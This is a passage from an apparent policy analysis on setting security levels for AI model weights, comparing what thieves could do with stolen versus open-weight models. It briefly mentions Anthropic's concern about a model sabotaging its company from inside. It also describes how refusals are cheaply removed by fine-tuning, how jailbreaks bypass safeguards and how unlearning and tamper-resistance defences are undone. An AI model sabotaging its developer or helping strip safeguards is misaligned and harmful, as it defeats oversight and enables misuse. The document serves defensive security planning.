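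### Why the rule needs a budget and a comparison

An attacker with enough money could make any model dangerous. With $1 billion, they could keep training a small, harmless model until it rivalled the best in the world, but the stolen weights would have contributed almost nothing to the result. If the rule set no limit on the attacker's spending, it would therefore put every model at SL5, including models that nobody has used for years.

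A thief could instead improve an open-weight model. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and fine-tune it. RAND noted that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Securing a secret model that is no better than a published one has similarly little value.

The rule has an upper limit on attacker budgets only because open-weight models exist. The more an attacker can spend, the more it can achieve with one of these free models, so above some budget it could reach a dangerous capability without stealing a model.

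This can be written precisely. Let C(b, t) be the best capability an attacker can reach with improvement budget b by time t. Write C_stolen(b, t) if the attacker starts from the stolen weights, and C_open(b, t) if it starts from the best open-weight model already published. Let T be the capability threshold. For an attacker class with budget b, theft makes the difference when, at some time t in the period the developer is planning for,

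C_stolen(b, t) ≥ T and C_open(b, t) < T.

The developer checks both conditions for each of RAND's five attacker classes and chooses the security level that stops the most capable class that meets them. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so the weaker classes are covered too.

The comparison with open-weight models matters because richer attackers are usually better at stealing models and can also spend more on improving them. RAND defined its classes so that each has all the capacities of the weaker ones. That definition concerns theft, but an organisation that can pay ten experienced hackers for several months can probably also pay a few machine-learning engineers. If class 3 can bring a stolen model to the threshold, so can classes 4 and 5. A developer that looked only at C_stolen would therefore end up at SL5 whenever any class could reach the threshold.

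Insiders are the main exception. An employee with access to the weights may be able to steal them at no cost but have no money to improve them. The employee could still sell the weights or post them online, so b should be the budget of whoever is likely to end up with them. The same applies to a state that gains little from stealing the weights but then loses its copy to a criminal group. Nobody can estimate such chains of events well, but a developer that ignores them will set the level too low.

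### A worked example

The model from the earlier sections scores 35 percent in tests, and $50,000 of fine-tuning raises its score to 60 percent, above the threshold of 50 percent. In the table below, the budgets for classes 1, 2, 3 and 5 are the sums RAND gave for a single theft, and the $30 million for class 4 is roughly the geometric mean of the budgets for classes 3 and 5. The scores are invented.

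| Attacker | Improvement budget | Stolen model after a year | Best open-weight model after a year | Does the theft make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | $1,000 | 37% | 15% | No, both fall short |
| Class 2 | $10,000 | 46% | 21% | No, both fall short |
| Class 3 | $1 million | 74% | 36% | Yes |
| Class 4 | $30 million | 86% | 47% | Yes |
| Class 5 | $1 billion | 95% | 80% | No, both reach 50% |

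Class 4 is the most capable attacker that would reach the threshold only by stealing the model, so the developer needs SL4. If a better open-weight model then appeared and class 4 could bring it to 55 percent, SL3 would be enough for this threshold. Once class 3 could also reach the threshold with a free model, the threshold would no longer justify any special protection, although a higher one might.

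Assuming a richer thief can lower the required security level, so it is not always the cautious choice. If the developer assumed a budget of $100 million for class 4 instead of $30 million, the open-weight score might rise above 50 percent, and the required level would fall to SL3. Real attackers within a class have different amounts to spend, so the developer should try a range of budgets for each class and use the highest level that results.

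The formula treats 49 and 51 percent as completely different and gives no weight to the class 5 attacker's gain from 80 to 95 percent. Using several thresholds would help with both problems. The larger budgets are also impractical to test, since no company will spend $1 billion to find out what a state could do with its model. A developer can measure the first two or three rows but has to extrapolate the rest.

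### How far behind open-weight models are

The lead that a stolen model would give depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first matching its score on a general index and the open weights becoming downloadable. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at launch. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so figures measured at launch understate the usual lag.

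Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On that estimate, the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do.

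For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the gap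 is about five months.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can, deliberately or not, train on material resembling the public tests. A thief cares about performance on real tasks, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide.

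None of these figures exactly fits the formula. They compare open-weight models with released closed models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a thief takes a model two months before its release and the usual lag is four months, the thief gains about six months. The figures also describe models before anyone has tried to improve them for a particular attack. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. If the same spending improves the open and closed models equally, the lag doesn't change, but the weaker model may have more room to improve.

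Some dangerous abilities are already available for free. In the Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks without human help. The article appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to do this at a sophisticated level. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but independent work had a similar result. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 about $1,000 of computing per attempt. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox.

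That is the whole budget of a class 1 attacker, although an amateur might struggle to set up the experiment as well as Epoch AI's researchers did. If a developer's threshold were the ability to turn a published fix into an attack, stealing the model would no longer make much difference to who can cross it. The developer would have to raise the threshold to something open-weight models can't yet do.

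Heavy security can be worthwhile even if it delays attackers by only a few months, because defenders can do a lot in that time. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners, and Fasano and colleagues report that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. If someone had stolen the weights in the first week, the defenders would have lost their head start.

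The lag could also grow if the few companies that publish their best models stop doing so, or if governments stop them. Mozilla notes that the US government recently debated a ban on open weights before deciding against it. C_open should therefore include only models that are already public. A developer can lower its security once the next open-weight model is released. If it does so earlier and the release never comes, it can't recover any weights stolen in the meantime.

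### A percentage of the training cost or a fixed sum

Anthropic's 2023 policy set the improvement budget at 1 percent of the cost of training the model. The budget is therefore $1 million for a $100 million training run and $10 million for a $1 billion run, even though thieves have no more money to spend in the second case. The budget also shrinks when training becomes more efficient. If a second company builds an equally capable model for $10 million, the assumed thief has only $100,000 to spend on improving it, although the model is just as useful to steal.

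A single percentage can't fit every attacker either. For the larger model, the 1 percent rule allows $10 million, which is ten times what RAND assumed a crime syndicate would spend on a theft and a hundredth of what it assumed for a top-priority state operation.

One advantage of the percentage is that a developer knows its own training costs much better than it knows criminals' finances, and an auditor can check the calculation. The budget doesn't need to grow with the training cost, though, because a test with a fixed budget already accounts for larger models costing more to fine-tune on the same amount of data. If $1 million buys less training on a larger model, the model will improve less, and C_stolen will be lower.

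A fixed sum for each attacker class therefore seems better. RAND's figures for the cost of a theft are a reasonable starting point, because an attacker willing to spend $1 million on getting the weights might well spend as much again on making them useful. This is a guess, and it may be too low for states, which can reuse hacking tools they already have and put more of the money into the model. The sums don't need to rise every time developers spend more on training, but tests of how much improvement they buy need to be repeated, because the same $1 million will buy more as methods get better and computing gets cheaper.

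### Chips, skilled staff and private data

A thief with enough money can still face other limits, most obviously a lack of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A government elsewhere could have the money for a large project and still have nowhere to run it, even if it is good at hacking. For example, RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, but the country would probably have trouble buying the most advanced chips.

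Fine-tuning a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a criminal group could rent them, perhaps under a false name. Running thousands of copies for months is harder to arrange and to hide. A developer should therefore assume that most serious thieves can fine-tune the model, but be less confident that they can repeat a large part of its training.

Thieves' second limit is skilled staff. The ten professionals in RAND's class 3 are there to steal the weights, and skill at break-ins doesn't make someone good at training very large models. This limit weakens if the developer's own methods leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for such know-how, parallel to those for weights, and warn that a leak could lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. A developer that keeps its weights at SL4 but its training code at a much lower level shouldn't assume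 that thieves will lack its best methods.

A thief may also need data that nobody sells, such as unpublished laboratory results. But some attackers have private data that the developer lacks. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported software flaws at a time, and a state could train a model for hacking on the flaws it has collected. Testers who fine-tune on public examples would then underestimate what the state could achieve.

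The budget b is therefore better written as a short profile than as a single number. For class 3, the profile might be $1 million, one year, three competent engineers, rented chips and only public data. Someone who disagrees with the resulting security level can then say which assumption they think is wrong.

### States that could train their own models

A state with enough money can train its own model, so it doesn't need to steal one. The formula can account for this by comparing the stolen model with the attacker's best alternative, either an open-weight model or one it trained itself. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it excluded targeted state attacks from its ASL-3 standard.

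This works for relatively few states. Only about 18 percent of recent computing capacity is located outside the United States and China, though some users rent chips in other countries. Most governments would struggle to train a model near the frontier and would have to use an open-weight one, as a criminal group would. For them, the original comparison with C_open still applies.

China is the hardest case. Its companies make the leading open-weight models and may have better ones in private, so China might gain only a few months by stealing an American model. Those months may add little to a major power's ability to design a known weapon, but they could matter more in automated AI research, because the model could help build its successor. For models that can automate such research, Anthropic says that developers and states bound by a credible safety regime need not count as threats to each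 other's weights. Diplomacy could therefore reduce the number of attackers a developer has to count, but only once an agreement is in place.

### Jailbreaks as the likelier route to mass misuse

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. It argued that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly change the risk.

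Anthropic was probably right that jailbreaks were more likely than theft of the weights. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a model, and a method that works can spread across the internet in a day. If a company has to choose between better filters and better protection of the weights, this is a good reason to spend more on the filters.

It is a weaker reason to ignore what a thief could add to the model. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but it can't do anything similar after a theft. The company also found that some jailbreaks make the model considerably less capable, whereas a thief can make it more capable. Many more people might use the weights than could steal them, since one employee could post them for everyone. Anthropic's report says that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that its weapons scenario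 depends on.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for AI research. It was concerned about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights. Its current recommendations do count theft as a threat once models can automate research. That change fits the formula, because more kinds of attackers have a reason to steal a more capable model.

### The cost to research

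Heavy security slows research, and the improved-capability rule would impose it earlier and on more models. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that were expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Safety research could also suffer, because some of it requires direct access to a model's weights.

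The burden is lighter at the lower levels. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it added more than 100 security controls and had 5.2 percent of its staff working on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected. It reported that stricter review of code changes did not slow its engineers significantly, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews. This is the company's own account, and ASL-3 doesn't cover the state attackers that RAND designed SL4 to defend against. RAND also thought that better software could ease the conflict at the higher levels by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy its weights.

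Security restrictions are hardest to justify when the developer has overestimated what a thief could do. If a company puts a model at SL4 because of an improvement no real attacker could make, it slows its researchers for no benefit. Developers therefore have good reason to measure C_stolen by experiment where possible, and to relax the security once open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models keep lagging by as much as they do now, the restrictions on any one model might last less than a year, though by then the company would probably have a newer model that needed them.

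## Measuring what fine-tuning adds to a stolen model

To estimate what a thief would achieve, a developer can copy its own model, spend a set sum on making the copy more dangerous, and test it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. A thief could do the same to stolen weights, so the experiment is also some of the best public evidence on the risks of theft.

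### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning can make a stolen model more dangerous by removing its refusals to help with tasks it can already do, or by enabling it to do tasks it used to fail. The two changes cost very different amounts, and a single before-and-after score doesn't show how much each contributed.

Removing refusals is cheap because the model already has the knowledge, and training only has to change whether it answers. Any willing answer counts as a success, and recognising one requires no training in biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used an extra round of training to bring gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its general abilities. They note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open-weight models. For the newer GLM-5.3,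 Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, which is close to the budget of a class 1 amateur.

Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But several of Claude's safeguards run on Anthropic's servers, so this result is little help in predicting how the weights would behave after a theft.

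Adding ability is harder and is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the best ones more likely. The thief needs practice tasks that resemble what they want the model to do, and a scoring method that the model can't easily exploit. The model also has to succeed some of the time, because otherwise training has no successes to reinforce.

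Because of this last condition, the same money buys much more improvement in a model that is already fairly close to succeeding. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 5 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent, so the training has a success to learn from on more than half of the tasks. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, that chance is below 2 percent and most of the computing is wasted.

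A stolen model's knowledge also limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use what it knows better, but it is a poor way to teach facts that were never in the training data. A thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, or let the model look things up.

A developer can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of added ability by testing the model as released, a version without refusals, and a version that also has extra training in the dangerous task. The example model scores 35 percent as released and 60 percent after $50,000 of fine-tuning, and the threshold is 50 percent. If the version without refusals scores 55 percent, most of the gain comes from removing refusals, and an amateur could cross the threshold. If it scores 37 percent, nearly all of the gain is added ability, and a thief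 needs money, data and skill to get it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they test versions of their models that rarely refuse, so they already count the cheap part of the improvement, which is removing refusals. For companies that do this, the current-capability rule and the improved-capability rule differ only in whether they count ability added by fine-tuning or better tools.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

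Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is generous for a model of this size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's old 1 percent rule would have allowed $42,000 for improving such a model. A seven-figure budget ranges from about 24 percent of the training cost to more than double it. An attacker with several million dollars would therefore be held back from training the model from scratch more by a lack of expertise than by a lack of money.

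In the experiment, OpenAI's researchers played the attacker and used the company's best reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to search the web while answering biology questions. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early trials had shown that it was furthest behind human experts there.

For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps of an attack. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area, and they doubted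 that extra fine-tuning would change that.

The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### What the fine-tuning changed

The table combines results from the paper and the model card. Their results differ slightly because the paper used a near-final version of the model.

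| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | 0%, because it refused | Above the experts |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 |
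| Mistakes in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert | Below the median expert |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert | Below the strong expert |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured; a professional could probably solve most | Slightly lower than after | Slightly higher, but within the margin of error; 3 points below o3 |
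| Five simulated networks, without hints | Not measured; a professional could probably solve all | 0% | 0% |

The most striking change, from zero to above the experts on the long-form questions, reflects the removal of refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to that and to web browsing. The protocol tests measure added ability better, and on those the model stayed below the experts even though the team had built training data specifically for that weakness.

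In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning achieved very little. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and several ways of using more computing at run time, but nothing added more than four percentage points.

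Overall, the fine-tuned model fell short of o3. In the paper's figures, it scored one point higher on the laboratory-knowledge test and lower on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

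The comparison with open-weight models slightly overstated what gpt-oss would add, because the team paid for expensive malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss but did none on the other models. This bias is cautious when deciding whether to publish a model, but in a decision about theft it would make the stolen model look more valuable than it is. A developer applying the test in the previous section should spend the same budget on fine-tuning the best open-weight model, although this could nearly double the cost of the experiment. Wallace and colleagues said they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model this way.

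The comparison can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open-weight model available, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI had to run further tests itself to see how much the newer models had narrowed the gap.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness in comparing each model only with its rivals. If every developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks harmless by comparison, but together the releases can push open-weight models past High. They therefore recommend looking at absolute capability too. The rule for choosing a security level has the same problem. A developer can correctly use it to decide when to stop guarding an ability that is already freely available, but can't use it to judge whether that ability should have become available.

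The experiment produces a maliciously fine-tuned model that is worth stealing, because it has no refusals and has had extra training on the dangerous task. A thief who took it would get the improvement without having to do the fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. A developer that runs this test on a secret model should protect the fine-tuned version according to its measured capability, or delete it once the tests are over.

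### METR's review of the method

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI limited the review to improvements to the testing that it could make within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks, and records of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

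METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of mistakes in published protocols. The earlier o3 had beaten the expert score on OpenAI's three other biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought ProtocolQA might decide whether a model counted as High. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested every model again. OpenAI also added the training data on protocol mistakes at METR's suggestion, so the most informative part of the biology experiment came partly from the outside review.

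Other urgent recommendations were to state what resources the attacker had, to show how results changed with more attempts, and to report refusals separately from failures caused by lack of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had met these. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR counts eight because it considers one of the urgent ones only partly addressed.

That request was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, explain its reasoning for them, or describe how it had registered them. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because outsiders can see roughly how capable the fine-tuned model was but can't check how far below the threshold it fell. A result just below the threshold would call for a much larger safety margin than one far below it.

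OpenAI also consulted SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It turned down three that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to use better scaffolding in all the tests, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought no other test could replace it.

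The review was a limited check on OpenAI because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed one reference to the earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential, but did not change its conclusions. Still, METR published its disagreement about the thresholds, and outside reviewers of unreleased models rarely get this much detail.

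### Less skilled thieves and stronger models

The experiment gives close to an upper limit on what a thief less skilled than OpenAI's researchers could have added to gpt-oss by fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice probably has. A class 2 attacker with $10,000 could remove the refusals and perhaps connect the model to a web browser, which would achieve much of the gain in biology, but the rest would be much harder to get.

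It is less of a limit for the best-resourced attackers. The team says its dataset was fairly small and incomplete, and its tools were simple. For example, its hacking exercises included no real zero-days, while a state may have a private collection of them. METR adds that OpenAI's assumptions excluded a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for ordinary research and then publishes the result. This is less likely to happen with stolen weights, because a legitimate company would hesitate to use them, but a state laboratory might not.

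The experiment is much weaker evidence about later models. According to the researchers, the hacking result was poor because gpt-oss had already had extensive training at long tasks, and its remaining weaknesses there were too general for a few hundred hacking exercises to fix. A stronger model might not have those weaknesses. It would then succeed at more of the exercises, so each round of training would have more successes to reinforce.

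Tests of GLM-5.3 show how much the starting point has changed. Irregular, an AI security research company, gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests. The scenarios differ from OpenAI's five networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but gpt-oss solved none of those networks even after special training.

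Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 had similar results. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of 100 tasks involving other software, it succeeded 4 percent of the time, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 scored zero. A researcher also had it work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and it combined several unknown flaws into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The developer had improved GLM-5.3 for general use, so these results don't show how much further a thief could improve it with hacking exercises. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, a much weaker model, can't show that either.

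Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent example of how much a model can gain from further training. The launch post on the Kimi website describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more computing spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 scored 33 percent on Moonshot's test of writing attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro with all of the extra training scored 90.5 percent.

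That is a gain of 57.5 points, and Moonshot says it did not set out to teach hacking. Over the same period, the model's score on the company's own long-horizon coding test rose only from about 56 to 61 percent. The two tests have different scales, so the gains can't be compared exactly. Still, a developer that watched only general coding scores could easily have missed the rise in hacking ability.

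Moonshot is a large AI company, and it has not said how much the training cost. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so training it takes far more hardware. A crime syndicate with $1 million probably couldn't repeat the training, while a state or a rival AI company might. The gpt-oss result therefore shouldn't reassure a developer whose model is much stronger or has had little post-training. That developer can reliably find out what fine-tuning adds only by repeating the experiment on its own model.

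### Making the improvement more expensive

A developer might be able to lower the security level a model needs by making the model harder to improve. Researchers have tried training models to resist later fine-tuning (tamper resistance) and to lose particular knowledge (unlearning).

These methods would have to raise the thief's costs a great deal. In the example from the previous section, class 4 attackers, who have $30 million to spend, determine the required level, SL4. A tenfold increase would raise the price of fine-tuning from $50,000 to $500,000, which even a class 3 crime syndicate could afford. To put the threshold out of reach for class 4, the defence would have to increase the price more than 600-fold.

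Current defences fall far short of this. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that exposes the model to simulated fine-tuning attacks during training. After fine-tuning on a mix of harmless and harmful examples, models protected by PATCHER complied with 21.9 to 30.8 percent of harmful requests, depending on the order of the examples. Models protected by TAR, an earlier defence, complied with 74.8 to 87.7 percent.

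PATCHER's advantage is smaller when compared with a model that had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which had a compliance rate of 30.2 to 44.5 percent. PATCHER reduced compliance by roughly a third from that baseline, and TAR was worse than no special defence. The attacker's choices mattered more than the defence, and a thief can try several training settings and keep the one that works. Under a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, changing a single setting raised compliance from 0.7 percent to 61 percent with PATCHER, and from 1.3 percent to 67.5 percent with the ordinary model.

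*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines whether such defences still work when the attacker keeps training. It covers six defended versions and one undefended version of each of four small open-weight models, and measures how harmful and how capable each model is at several points during 84 training runs. It argues that a defence can resist well at first and then erode as training continues. This makes short tests misleading, because a thief can train for longer than the tester did. The paper plots its results against the amount of training, in what it calls cost curves. These would also suit a developer choosing a security level, who could read off what each class of attacker could afford.

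Unlearning has done no better. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid the best available unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even modest fine-tuning jobs usually take hundreds of steps. Unlearning is probably this easy to undo because it mostly suppresses knowledge and leaves much of it in the weights.

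Most work on tamper resistance also protects refusals, while the improved-capability rule mainly concerns added ability. Tamper resistance protects only the copy that has been through the defensive training. Developers usually keep earlier copies on their servers, and a thief who takes one of those avoids the defence. For now, a developer should probably not choose a lower security level because of either method.

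### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. Filtering has an advantage over tamper resistance and unlearning when someone steals the model, because the earlier copies on the developer's servers lack the material too.

Filtering training data seems to work best for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, hundreds of times more than the unlearning methods withstood in the other study, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, so a thief could get round part of the protection by supplying the right documents or letting the model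 search for them.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To test whether using less biology data mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction and performed about as well on other tasks. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed similarly on biology.

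Wallace and colleagues suggest that a thief might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology. But they also say that restoring the filtered documents could improve the model further. Both could be true, because the comparison covers general biology data, which OpenAI had only reduced, while the filter targeted the most dangerous documents. Nobody has published a test of how much a thief would gain by restoring those documents.

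Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced its model's increased hacking ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The score fell from 90.5 to 81 percent.

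Moonshot had gained 57.5 points over K3 and lost 9.5 of them, about a sixth, by removing the security data. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other training, probably in general coding. The drop may somewhat understate the effect of the security data, because the model had three attempts at each task and its score with that data, 90.5 percent, was close to the maximum. Its failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent without the data, and harder tasks might have shown a bigger difference. A model that succeeds on four-fifths of these tasks is still a capable hacking tool.

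Moonshot says it did not want its open-weight model to push hacking ability beyond what closed models could already do. It also says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison because it is based on an internal test. AISI's later comparison with Claude Mythos 5, a model about five months older, supports Moonshot's claim about the length of the delay and confirms that the filtered model is very capable.

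Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on security tasks again. The version that scored 90.5 percent shows that the model can reach at least that level, although Moonshot hasn't said what the missing training would cost. Moonshot trained that version for comparison, but it is also a good target for a thief because it is more dangerous than the published model. If Moonshot still has the weights, it needs to protect them.

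A company that sells access to a closed model has less reason to filter out hacking ability, since customers want the same skills for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. It can keep the ability and guard the weights. Few customers need detailed knowledge of how to make biological weapons, so filtering out that knowledge is a sensible addition to security. But the evidence from gpt-oss is a reason to test whether the filtering worked before relying on it.

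### Whether AI can do the thief's work

The limits on unskilled thieves could weaken if AI systems can do the fine-tuning for them. In OpenAI's experiment, Wallace and colleagues already used o3 to help prepare the practice material on protocols and to list the websites to block during the hacking exercises. They designed the training themselves, and a thief without their skill would need AI help with that too.

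A thief doesn't need to invent anything, because the published fine-tuning methods are good enough to start with. An AI assistant would only have to apply them competently. But a thief who can't judge the assistant's work may pay for fine-tuning that doesn't improve the model. This difficulty protects better against misuse in biology, where checking the results takes a laboratory, than in hacking, where the thief can see whether the attack works.

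AI could also help thieves improve a model more for the same money. Suppose an AI assistant could plan training that needed half as much computing as an expert team's plan. A crime syndicate with $1 million could then make improvements that would cost the experts $2 million. Companies that sell such assistants would struggle to prevent this, because most fine-tuning work looks the same whether or not its purpose is harmful. A thief could also avoid those companies by using the stolen model itself to plan the training.

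If the assistant's efficiency then doubled every three months, after a year it would be 32 times as efficient as the experts, and the syndicate's $1 million would buy more than the $30 million assumed for class 4. These rates are invented, but even much slower progress would be a reason to put a date on any estimate of what a given sum can buy.

AI help would make open-weight models cheaper to improve as well, so, like a larger assumed budget, it could lower rather than raise the required security level. More attackers could cross the threshold, which would make the world more dangerous, but stronger protection of this one model would do less to stop them.

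## Measuring what tools, scaffolding and more computing at run time add

A thief can also make a stolen model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools, a better scaffold or more time to work. These improvements help with different tasks, which makes their benefits hard to compare. Researchers have therefore tried to express the benefits in a common unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

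*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computing would have improved the model by the same amount. A tester measures the model's score with and without the enhancement, then uses scores from larger models in the same family to find how much training computing would match the enhanced score without the enhancement. The gain is that amount divided by the model's actual training computing.

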